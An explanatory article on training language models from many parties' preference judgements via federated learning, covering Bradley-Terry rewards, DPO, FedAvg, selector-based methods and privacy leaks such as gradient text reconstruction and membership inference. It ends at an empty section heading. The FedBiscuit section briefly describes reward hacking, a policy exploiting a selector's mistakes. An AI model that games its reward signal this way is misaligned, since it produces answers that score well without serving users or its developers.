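# Learning human preferences from many parties without pooling their data

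## What preference learning and federated learning are

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Federated learning lets many parties train one model together while each party keeps its own data. Combining the two lets people shape a language model with their judgements without handing those judgements over.

Suppose several hospitals use the same AI assistant to draft replies to patients. Doctors at each hospital see two drafts and send the better one, which creates a record of what a good reply looks like. Combining all the hospitals' records should produce a better assistant than using one hospital's alone, but no hospital wants to give its patients' questions to the others or to the company that makes the assistant. A million phone users are in much the same position. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference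 for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which a language model gives two replies to a user's everyday question and the user picks one. The model's developer could learn a lot from those picks, but many users would rather the developer never read them.

Each hospital or phone in these examples is a *client*, meaning it holds its own data and takes part in joint training. The company or institution that coordinates the training runs the *server*.

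### From comparisons to a better model

Preference learning uses *comparisons*, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer someone preferred. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

A comparison gives an order but no score. To get from one to the other, most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of somebody preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

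$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives an even split.

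Nobody observes these rewards, so developers train a *reward model* to estimate them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. For each comparison the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other nearly three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart had the person chosen A. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best predict people's choices.

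Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward model to adjust a language model. Lambert outlines three steps: train a language model to follow instructions; collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them; then have the language model produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The language model being adjusted is called the *policy*. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a language model, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. It is the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down.

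A reward model is a reasonable guide only for answers like those it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far from them can earn high scores for answers that nobody would like. The last step of RLHF therefore maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the model it started from. That divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

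Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known fact about the penalised objective: its best policy $\pi$ has an exact formula. Take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, the formula becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

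where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $Z$ the rescaling factor. $Z$ is far too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. The policy's own probabilities can then stand in for the rewards in the loss above. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one has an implied reward gap of about 0.14, or a predicted preference of 53%.

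In tests on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was at least as good as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, and much simpler to train. But DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, including the idea that one hidden reward function lies behind everybody's choices, which causes problems later.

### One round of federated averaging

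Both losses are averages over comparisons, and each term involves only one comparison, so the total splits by client. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ comparisons and $L_k$ is the average loss on them, the overall loss is $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} L_k$. Each client can work on its own term without seeing the other clients' data.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, built federated averaging, or FedAvg, on this split. They designed it with phones in mind, but the example here uses three hospitals. At the start of each round, the server sends the current model to the clients it has picked for that round. Suppose one of the model's parameters is 0.50. Each hospital trains its copy on its own comparisons, and the parameter moves to 0.60 at the first hospital, 0.40 at the second and 0.90 at the third. The hospitals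 upload their new parameters or, equivalently, their *updates* (+0.10, −0.10 and +0.40), while the comparisons stay at the hospitals. The server then averages the parameters, weighting each hospital by its amount of data. If the hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 comparisons, the new value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57, and the next round starts from there.

These weights are natural for the loss as written, but they count the first hospital's values six times as heavily as the third's. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) reports that averaging systematically under-serves the groups a model fits worst.

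McMahan and colleagues had clients take many training steps between uploads, rather than report to the server after every step, because phones have processing power to spare but slow connections. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging separately trained networks can fail, however. When they averaged two digit-recognising networks that had started from different random parameters, the result performed badly. When both networks had started from the same parameters and then trained on different examples, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. The server's broadcast therefore gives clients both the latest version of the model and a common starting point, without which their parameters would not be comparable.

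Language models have billions of parameters, so sending them back and forth is slow. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ it adapts and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this shrank the file of trained weights from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At one megabyte a second, which McMahan and colleagues took as a typical upper limit for phone uploads, sending the file would take 35 seconds instead of four days.

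Federated learning works differently across phones than across organisations such as hospitals. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) puts the number of clients at up to millions for phones and usually no more than a hundred for organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a server training on phones typically picks between 50 and 5,000 of them per round, and may accept only those that are idle, charging and on free Wi-Fi. At least one in twenty tends to drop out during the round. A given phone will probably take part only once, and the server keeps no identifier to find it again. An organisation can take part in every round and carry information from one to the next.

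A preference-learning method that has to track which clients tend to agree is much easier to run among twenty hospitals than among a large, changing set of phones. But a phone usually holds one person's judgements, while a hospital's update combines the judgements of all its doctors before it reaches the server.

### Why the comparisons stay with the clients

All of this is necessary only because the clients have reasons not to send in their comparisons for *pooled training*, the ordinary kind in which all the data first go to one place.

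Both the prompt and the choice in a comparison can reveal private information about the person who makes it. A question about a lump or about mixing two medicines is health information. Somebody who picks one of two answers about abortion, or about whether to keep a religious fast during an illness, discloses something about their politics or faith, even if anybody might ask the question. Wu and colleagues add that language models that run on the phone itself encourage more of these sensitive questions, since users can expect that nobody else will read them.

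Privacy law may also limit pooling. Wu and colleagues write that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act prohibit training on users' private data without explicit consent. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously in *FedRLHF* that centralising patients' data and feedback for a healthcare assistant could violate the GDPR or HIPAA, the American law on health records. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, write that data-protection rules and limits on sharing across jurisdictions are often obstacles to pooling data. The more cautious claims are safer to rely on, because all three come from computer-science papers that mention the law as motivation and don't analyse it. Whether a particular group of hospitals may pool its records will depend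 on the country, the data and what the patients agreed to.

Organisations also have commercial reasons not to pool their data. Fan and colleagues mention intellectual property and competitive advantage, and Avent and colleagues note that partners in a federation may be business rivals, each worried that its data will improve a competitor's product. Even a single company may be unable to combine its own data from different regions.

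Keeping comparisons local avoids creating a central store that somebody could steal or misuse, but it does not by itself make the comparisons private, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

### Different questions and opposite answers

Clients' data are never alike, and for preference learning it matters a great deal how they differ.

Clients may collect comparisons on different topics. For example, doctors at a children's hospital compare answers about fevers and vaccines, while doctors at a cancer centre compare answers about chemotherapy. If doctors from both places would make the same choice whenever they saw the same pair of answers, a single reward function fits them all, though each hospital's data cover only some of its inputs. Avent and colleagues call this feature distribution skew and consider training one shared model a sensible response.

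Clients may also give opposite answers to the same question. For example, some people prefer a simple explanation to a technical one while others prefer the reverse, and more data won't show which of them is right. Avent and colleagues call this case "same features, different label" and suggest that some form of *personalisation*, adapting the model to each client, may be essential.

Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer answer A and 30% firmly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.7$, a reward gap of about 0.85. One undecided person who chose A seven times in ten would produce the same gap. The reward model therefore does not distinguish a divided population from a single undecided person, and a policy trained on it will lean towards A for everybody, including the 30% who firmly wanted B.

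Kim and colleagues simulated an extreme case, with 40 clients in four equal groups with opposed tastes (simple or PhD-level explanations, humorous or serious ones). A single reward model trained with FedAvg predicted the clients' choices 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Training on pooled data reached only 50.45%, so the failure came from the disagreement in the data. Separate models, one for each true group, reached 92.2%. Real people are less neatly opposed than these simulated clients, so a shared model should usually do better than this.

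Federated learning developed around clients with different inputs. McMahan and colleagues worried that one phone's data would not represent the whole population and that some phones would hold far more data than others, but neither problem involves disagreement about the right answer. Avent and colleagues observe that most experiments with artificially varied clients split an existing dataset by label, so one client might hold pictures of threes and another pictures of sevens, but the clients agree on which digit each picture shows. Their survey also mentions that people label sentiment differently and differ in the next word they would type. But in 2024 *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* still listed inconsistent labels for the same inputs among the less explored problems.

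Only opposite answers can reflect a conflict of values, and not all of them do. Someone may have tapped the wrong button. One doctor may know a fact that the other doesn't, or may have a different patient in mind, in which case a fuller prompt would resolve the disagreement. These cases are also hard to distinguish at the server, because it receives updates rather than comparisons, and because clients mostly write their own prompts, so two of them will rarely judge the same pair. When updates from two hospitals push a parameter in opposite directions, their doctors may disagree about what makes a good answer, or their patients may just have different illnesses.

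## Choosing what each client sends to the server

In the example of federated averaging, three hospitals each moved one parameter and sent the change to the server. That parameter could belong to several different models. The choice affects how much computing power the hospitals need, how much data crosses the network and what the server learns about each of them. Clients can send:

- updates to the policy, the language model that will answer people's questions;
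- updates to a reward model, or to a *selector*, a model that reads two answers and picks the better one;
- scores for answers that the server's policy has written;
- votes between two such answers.

When clients send policy updates, they do nearly all the work. In the other cases, the server trains the policy, and the clients only supply the judgements that guide the training.

### Updates to the policy

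The most direct method is federated DPO. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built it by putting the DPO loss inside federated averaging. Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. In each round, the clients train this model for a few steps on their own comparisons, and the server averages the results.

The reference model in the DPO loss stays the same in every round, so the loss penalizes drift from the original model rather than from the latest averaged model.

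Ye and colleagues chose DPO over a reward model with reinforcement learning because full RLHF would need separate training runs for the reward model and the policy. Reinforcement learning is also unstable, and a failed run involving many clients takes a lot of work to debug or restart.

In one set of tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the clients trained and sent only LoRA matrices. These held 4.2 million parameters (0.06% of the total), or about 8 megabytes at two bytes each. Jiang notes in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters sent, so small adapters like these solve most of the network problem. Jiang also analyses a version with no server, in which each client averages its model with its neighbours' and traffic grows with the number of neighbours.

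Adapters do much less to reduce each client's computing. Each client must still store and run the whole model, which takes about 7 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Ye and colleagues ran their preference training on an A100, a data-centre chip. A hospital could rent one, but a phone has no comparable chip. The server must also give every client a copy of the policy, which a company that sells access to its model may refuse to do.

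*Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that DPO works poorly when clients hold little data or very uneven amounts. Clients' preferences may also conflict, and according to *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026), plain federated DPO cannot remove the error this causes. Ye and colleagues list conflicting preferences among the problems still to solve. Their test of helpfulness divided a single dataset among five clients, so the clients had little reason to disagree.

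### Reinforcement learning at the client

FedRLHF, the system that Fan and colleagues built, also sends policy updates, but each client runs reinforcement learning in place of DPO. A client lets its copy of the policy act, collects its own user's feedback on the results, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The reward is

$$R_k = R^0_k + \lambda H_k$$

where $R^0_k$ is a reward that comes with the task, $H_k$ is the feedback from client $k$'s user and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. The client uploads the change in its policy, and the server adds the average change to the shared model. Clients can use different reward functions, and none of those functions leaves its client.

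Fan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the clients were ten users of the film-rating site MovieLens, and a small neural network predicted whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A program used the users' real ratings to simulate the feedback. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The model worked far better for some users than for others, with the correlation between its ranking of films and the user's own ranging from 0.06 to 0.61.

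The second task is closer to training an assistant. Five clients, each with about 10,000 film reviews, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive reviews. A sentiment classifier replaced human feedback. Each client combined the classifier's score with a reward for fluent text, giving sentiment a weight that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across clients. Training on pooled data earned slightly higher rewards at first, but FedRLHF overtook it after about 1,500 samples.

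That result comes from a single random seed, so it is weak evidence that federated training beats pooled training, though it suggests that keeping the data apart did little harm here. The clients' preferences were also easy to reconcile, since clients differed in how much they cared about positive sentiment but none wanted negative reviews.

FedRLHF requires more work from clients than federated DPO does. Each client has to generate new answers as well as train on them, and somebody has to judge those answers during training. Federated DPO can use existing comparisons, such as ones a hospital's doctors made months ago.

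### FedBis: sending a selector

Wu and colleagues designed FedBis to move all of the policy's training from the clients to the server. The clients train a selector together, and the server then uses it to train the policy.

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so training it on a comparison means running it on both answers and keeping the intermediate results of both runs in memory. A selector does a similar job, but it reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs "A" or "B". Training it is therefore an ordinary classification problem, and Wu and colleagues report that it needs much less computation.

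FedBis works as follows:

1. Each client stores every comparison twice, once with the preferred answer in position A and once with it in position B. Otherwise the selector might learn to favour a position.
2. The clients train one selector by federated averaging. It starts as a pretrained language model that can output only the two letters, and the clients send only LoRA updates.
3. The server takes prompts of its own, has the policy write several answers to each, and runs the selector on every pair. Four answers to a prompt give six pairs.
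4. The server trains the policy with DPO on these artificial comparisons.

The server's policy can be much larger than the selector, and its owner can keep the policy secret. In one experiment, a selector with half a billion parameters guided a policy with 7 billion.

The server gets a model of its clients' shared preferences, which it can apply to any pair of answers. The method depends on the selector choosing well on the server's prompts. If patients ask the hospitals about chemotherapy but the server's prompts are about cooking, the selector's choice between two recipes is only a guess at which one the doctors would prefer.

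### FedBiscuit: several selectors and a vote

Wu and colleagues saw two weaknesses in using a single selector. Clients with different preferences push it towards different choices, which slows training. A policy can also learn to exploit the selector's mistakes, producing answers that the selector picks but that are no better, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Their second method, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors, which they hope will be harder to exploit because a policy would have to exploit most of them instead of just one.

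Training begins with a warm-up in which the server trains each selector in turn for 50 rounds, with a random set of clients in every round, so the selectors end up slightly different. The server then sends all the selectors to every client. Each client measures every selector's loss on comparisons it has set aside for testing, and reports the losses. The server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest loss, on the assumption that clients who share a selector also share preferences. After that, each client trains only its assigned selector, and the server repeats the assignment every 50 or 100 rounds.

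This procedure could assign most clients to one selector and only a few to another, which would then overfit to those few clients' preferences. FedBiscuit therefore keeps the number of clients per selector equal to within one. When a selector has too many clients, the server moves the extra clients to their next-best selectors.

Finally, the selectors vote on each pair of answers that the server's policy generates, and the answer with the majority of votes counts as better. The number of selectors is always odd to avoid ties.

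FedBiscuit trains a single policy on the selectors' majority vote, which limits how much clustering can help a minority. Suppose 40 clients like short answers, 20 like long ones, and the server trains three selectors. If the clustering works perfectly, two selectors learn to pick short answers and one learns to pick long ones. Short answers then win every vote by two to one, so the policy learns to give everyone short answers, even though one selector may capture the minority's preference accurately.

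Regrouping also adds traffic, because every client has to download every selector. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on summaries, this adds about 1,100 downloads to the 2,500 ordinary ones over the whole run. A bigger obstacle is that every client has to be reachable for each regrouping, which is much more practical for hospitals than for phones.

### How well the selectors worked

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summarising and answering questions. For summaries, the clients were 53 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts for an earlier project. Each had made between 1 and 12,985 comparisons. Five clients took part in each of 500 rounds. Afterwards Auto-J, a language model trained to judge text, compared the policy's summaries of 6,553 other posts with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons the policy won, using selectors with half a billion parameters.

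| Preference training | Gemma-2B policy | LLaMA-2-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.27% | 76.79% |
| Federated DPO | 49.03% | 77.02% |
| FedBis | 86.69% | 89.63% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 78.45% | 83.29% |
| FedBiscuit, five selectors | 73.97% | 82.04% |

Federated DPO made the smaller policy much worse and the larger one no better or worse, while FedBis improved both. Wu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because DPO works best on answers like those the policy already generates, whereas the annotators had compared summaries from other sources. FedBis instead trains the policy on its own answers, which the selector labels.

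If that is the reason, the gap has little to do with federated learning and might shrink in practice. In the phone scheme Wu and colleagues have in mind, users choose between two replies from a language model on their own phone. If that model is the one being trained, federated DPO would also learn from the policy's own answers. The experiments also don't include a run on pooled data, so they don't show how much either method loses by not pooling the comparisons.

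Larger selectors did not reliably give better policies, which helps clients whose hardware can only run small ones. With FedBis and the Gemma policy, a selector with 1.5 billion parameters reached 82.45% and one with 7 billion reached 82.56%, both below the smallest selector's 86.69%.

For question answering, Wu and colleagues simulated 200 clients from Reddit questions, treating the answer with more likes as the preferred one. They divided the questions so that each client held a different mix of 18 subject areas. GPT-4-turbo compared the policies' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers. The Gemma policy's length-corrected win rate was 2.40% without preference training, 3.28% after federated DPO and at best 4.58%, after FedBis. For LLaMA the figures were 4.80%, 4.98% and 5.25%, and FedBiscuit reached 5.63%. These gains are far smaller than those on summaries, partly because a model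 with 2 billion parameters can often beat a Reddit user's summary but seldom beats GPT-4.

Wu and colleagues conclude that clustering helps with questions but not with summaries. The annotators who compared summaries had met from time to time to agree on their standards, so there was little disagreement for clustering to detect. Splitting the clients among three selectors also left each selector with less data. With five clients in a round, the average selector received fewer than two updates. In the question task, the clients had different mixes of topics, which clustering could detect.

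The results support this account only loosely. On summaries, FedBiscuit beat FedBis in all four comparisons that used Gemma models as selectors and lost the other ten. On questions, it won seven of twelve, and most of the gaps were within the combined uncertainty of the two scores. The question task was also a poor test of disagreement between people. No question went to more than one client, and the labels came from whole communities' likes, so the clients' data differed mainly in the topics of the questions.

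Both judges, Auto-J and GPT-4-turbo, were language models with no information about the clients' preferences. A higher win rate means that one of these models rated the text more highly. The 53 annotators might have agreed with the ratings, but they were not consulted.

### Scores for the server's answers

Clients can also keep their models and send only the models' outputs. The server generates answers with its policy and sends them to the clients, and each client returns a score for each answer. An answer takes up roughly two kilobytes, so sending 4,000 of them uses about as much traffic as sending one 8-megabyte adapter.

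No doctor will rate thousands of answers a day, so a client needs an automatic way to score them. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) built a small model for this in *PluralLLM*. It predicts how a group of people would answer a question. Each client represented one group of respondents to the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys, and had data on what share of its group picked each option for every question.

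A 7-billion-parameter language model first turns each question and answer into a list of numbers. It does this only once, and the client then trains only a small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. The transformer takes as input some of the group's questions and the share of the group that chose each answer, and learns to predict the shares for the other questions. The server combines the clients' transformers with FedAvg. Because the transformer learns to work from examples, it can make predictions for a new group from a few of that group's answers, with no further training.

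Srewa and colleagues trained on 60% of the groups, tested on the other 40%, and compared the result with the same transformer trained on pooled data. The federated version neared its final loss after 634 rounds, and the pooled version neared its own after 1,180 epochs, or passes through the data. The researchers call this 46% faster. But every client made six passes through its own data in each round, so the federated version made about 3,800 passes and needed more computation than the pooled version. Its predictions for new groups were also about 4% closer to the real answers, which the extra training may also explain. The comparison does show that keeping the groups' data apart did no visible harm.

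In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) then used this predictor to train a policy. In each iteration, the server's policy answers a batch of survey questions, and each group's predictor scores the answers locally. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward, using a rule that determines whose preferences count most, and updates the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues kept this setup, with the predictor frozen.

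When clients send scores, the server receives each group's score for each answer separately, which it needs to detect that one group is doing badly. FedAvg doesn't provide this information, because a parameter update does not show how a client would score any particular answer. However, sending scores requires clients to stay online throughout the policy's training and the server to wait for them in every iteration, which is reasonable for organisations but unrealistic for most phones.

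### Votes

A vote is the smallest message a client can send. The server sends two answers, and the client replies with one bit to say which is better. A person can cast the vote, so the device doesn't have to train or run a model. The server needs only the totals. Apple polls iPhones in a similar way, with random noise in each reply.

The server writes the prompts in both voting and scoring, so people's own prompts never leave their devices. But the server's prompts then have to cover the topics people care about. If patients have started to worry about a new drug and none of the server's prompts mentions it, the policy won't learn how to discuss it, no matter how many votes are collected.

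A vote also leaves out how strongly somebody prefers an answer. In their evaluation of federated RLHF, Srewa and colleagues found that detailed rewards worked much better than coarse ones. The detailed rewards measured how close the policy's predicted shares came to the group's. The coarsest reward was 1 if the policy put four options in exactly the group's order and 0 for any of the other 23 orders, so a nearly correct order earned the same as a completely wrong one. But the detailed and coarse rewards were used on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. A choice between two answers is also easier to get right than an exact order of four.

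### Local reward models and a shared router

When clients specialise in different topics, combining all their opinions can override the most informed one. If FedBiscuit's clusters form around topics, for example, two selectors trained on other subjects can outvote the one trained on chemotherapy. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoR (mixture of rewards), a system that relies only on the most relevant client. It was built for models that answer questions about images.

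Each client trains a reward model on its own comparisons and never shares it. Since nobody averages these models, they can have different sizes and designs. Their scores may then fall on different scales, so each client subtracts its average score and divides by the standard deviation.

Next, the clients use FedAvg to train a *router*, a small network that takes a question and an answer and predicts which client's data they most resemble. To train the policy, the server has it generate several answers to public questions. The router picks one client for each answer, and that client returns one number. The server keeps adjusting the router as the policy's answers change.

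In a February 2026 version of the paper, Lu and colleagues had clients upload their reward models to the server and download everyone else's, and assumed the server was honest. In the later design, clients don't share their reward models with anyone.

In the main experiment, one client had questions on diagrams, another on books, maps and posters, and a third on position. The policy answered 76.4% of such questions correctly before training and 80.0% after training with MoR. Combining the clients' reward models with FedAvg instead lowered accuracy to 69.7%, and averaging all three clients' scores lowered it to 62.7%. MoR also lowered accuracy when used without rescaling the scores (62.1%) or with a fixed router (68.4%).

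These questions had correct answers, so the clients were specialists rather than people with opposing values. The router's training suits that case because it teaches the router only whose data a question resembles, not which answers that client prefers. If two hospitals receive the same questions and their doctors want opposite answers, the router has no good basis for choosing between them. Even among specialists, a method that combined every client's score did slightly better than consulting one client when the training questions came from outside all the clients' data.

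The server sees the router updates and the scores. Lu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use the scores to work out which comparisons a client had trained on, and the attack did no better than guessing. However, a server that can have a client score any answer can learn that client's preferences by requesting enough scores. The test does not cover this simpler risk.

MoR uses far less traffic than sending whole reward models back and forth. But it can use more than sending LoRA adapters, because the server has to send images to the clients for scoring. Sending text instead of images would use much less traffic.

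### Matching the message to the clients

What clients should send to the server depends mostly on their hardware, how often the server can reach them, and whether the policy's owner is willing to share the policy.

| What the client sends | Work at the client | Traffic | What the server sees without extra protection | Situations it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy updates from DPO | Trains the full policy, usually through an adapter | One adapter each way per round | Each client's policy update | A few organisations with data-centre chips, a policy they may all hold, and stored comparisons of answers like its own |
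| Policy updates from reinforcement learning | Generates answers, collects feedback and trains the policy | The same | Each client's policy update | The same organisations, when users can give feedback during training |
| Updates to one selector | Trains a model that can be much smaller than the policy | A smaller adapter each way per round | Each client's selector update, and the finished selector | Clients with modest hardware who mostly agree, and a policy that is large or secret |
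| Updates to one of several selectors | The same, plus regular tests of every selector | The same, plus every selector at each regrouping | The same, plus each client's loss on every selector | Clients with varied data whom the server can reach again and again |
| Scores for every answer | Trains or runs a local scoring model | Answers down, numbers up, throughout the policy's training | Each client's opinion of each answer | Organisations or communities that stay online, when the server has to track how each one fares |
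| Scores from one client chosen by a router | Trains a reward model and helps to train the router | Router updates, then answers down and numbers up | Router updates and the chosen client's scores | Specialists in different topics, including those with incompatible models |
| Votes | Almost none if a person votes | Two answers down, one bit up | Individual votes, or only totals if something hides the votes | Very large numbers of phones, and questions that the server already knows to ask |

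## What a client's messages reveal, and hiding them from the server

Several parties might try to learn about a client's comparisons. The server receives every message the clients send. The other clients receive a new shared model in each round, built from everyone's updates. Later, anyone may query the finished assistant, or download it if its owner publishes it.

Cryptography or special hardware can hide a client's individual message from the server. Neither changes the shared model the round produces, so other clients and later users can learn as much from it as before. The usual way to limit what they learn is to add random noise during training.

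### Text in the updates

An update contains only numbers, but those numbers depend on the text the client trained on. Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) showed in *DAGER* that a server can often reconstruct the text from them, even if it follows the training procedure exactly and only studies what it receives. They used gradients, the directions of change that a model computes from a batch of text. With LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, they reconstructed batches of 128 short texts, and the word overlap between the originals and the reconstructions scored 98 to 99.7 out of 100 on three datasets. With the much smaller GPT-2 and the same batch size, the score was between 0 and 30.

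The difference comes from the width of the models. GPT-2 represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers, and LLaMA-2 uses a list of 4,096. If a batch has fewer tokens than the list has numbers, almost no tokens except those in the batch are consistent with its gradient. With more tokens, their traces in the gradient overlap and the method fails. Larger models therefore expose more text, and clients with little data are easier targets. For example, ten comparisons of 300 tokens each total 3,000 tokens, which is within LLaMA-2's limit.

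Federated clients usually take many training steps before they upload anything, and they often send only a LoRA adapter. The attack still worked in both cases. Petrov and colleagues scored 95 on GPT-2 after a client had made ten passes over 16 texts, and 94 to 95 on LLaMA-2 with an adapter. But the adapter's matrices were 256 numbers wide, and a much narrower adapter should expose less to this method.

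Later attacks are harder to defeat with large batches or a little noise:

- Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, used batches of 16 long film reviews and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On a measure that also takes word order into account, they scored 76, against 32 for the DAGER method. They still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.
- Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, scored 92 to 99 on Gemma-3-4B with batches of one to eight passages, each 16 tokens long. They then added noise to the gradients, at a level that did little harm to training. DAGER recovered nothing, but TIGER still scored 71 on single passages and 19 on batches of eight.

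*Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also concludes that larger batches alone do not guarantee privacy.

These experiments used models that were learning to predict the next word or to classify texts, and not models learning from comparisons. Still, training a selector is a classification task. DPO's gradient is also built from next-word gradients. For a prompt $x$ with answers A and B, let

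$$v = \nabla \log \pi(A \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(B \mid x)$$

and let $h$ be the policy's implied reward gap between A and B. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,v \ \text{ if the person chose A}, \qquad +\beta\,\sigma(h)\,v \ \text{ if the person chose B}.$$

The text and the model determine $v$, and the person's choice determines which way the gradient points along it. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the line along $v$ the preference axis. If the server knows both answers, perhaps because its own model wrote them, the direction of a single comparison's gradient reveals the choice. An update based on many comparisons mixes their directions, which makes each choice harder to infer.

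### Small messages can reveal more

Extracting text from an 8-megabyte adapter requires an elaborate attack, but some much smaller messages reveal a client's preferences without any attack.

In FedBiscuit, each client reports its average loss on every selector so that the server can group similar clients. Suppose one selector favours answers that advise patients to break a religious fast when they are ill, and another favours answers that help them keep it. A client reports a loss of 1.61 on the first and 0.22 on the second, which means that the first selector typically gave the client's choices a probability of about 20%, and the second about 80%. The server has both selectors and can find out what each one favours, so it can tell from the losses that this client tends to prefer answers that help patients keep the fast. Wu and colleagues introduced this step because privacy prevents clients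 from sharing their data, but the losses still summarise that data.

Scores reveal a client's preferences directly. If the server asks a hospital to score two answers about abortion, the scores show which answer the hospital prefers and how strongly, while a one-bit vote shows only which one it prefers.

### What the finished model reveals

Someone who sees only the finished model can attempt *membership inference*, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. For preference data, the record is a comparison the attacker already has, such as a sensitive question with two answers. Learning that the comparison was in one clinic's training data could link it to that clinic's patients.

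Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested the attack on models trained in the ordinary way, on pooled data. They measured how often it ranked a comparison from the training data above one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral and comparisons of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the attack scored 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

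DPO leaks more because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the attack relies on those shifts. With a separate reward model, the comparisons affect the policy only through the scores the reward model gives to the policy's own answers. In the Stack Exchange test, the policy trained by reinforcement learning also earned a higher average reward than the DPO policy, so the extra privacy did not reduce quality.

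The attack was much weaker on film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one, scoring 0.56 for Mistral with DPO. Feng and colleagues explain that a large model learns such an easy rule almost at once, with little need to memorise individual examples. If that is right, people whose preferences are hard to predict from everyone else's may be more exposed, though the study did not test this.

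Feng and colleagues also gave the attacker the model's exact probabilities and a version of the model from before preference training. An attacker can get both for many downloadable models, but not through an ordinary chat window.

Using a separate reward model limits what the policy can reveal about the comparisons, but not what the reward model can reveal, because it is trained on them directly. In FedBis, the selector plays the same role as the reward model, and every participating client receives it. FedBis trains its policy with DPO, but on artificial comparisons, so the policy should leak less about the clients' own comparisons than one trained with federated DPO.

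A reward model can also leak information about its training data when its owner keeps the model private. Some assistants write several answers to each question and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that each choice reveals a little about the training data, and that the leakage adds up over many queries.

### Adding up numbers that the server cannot see

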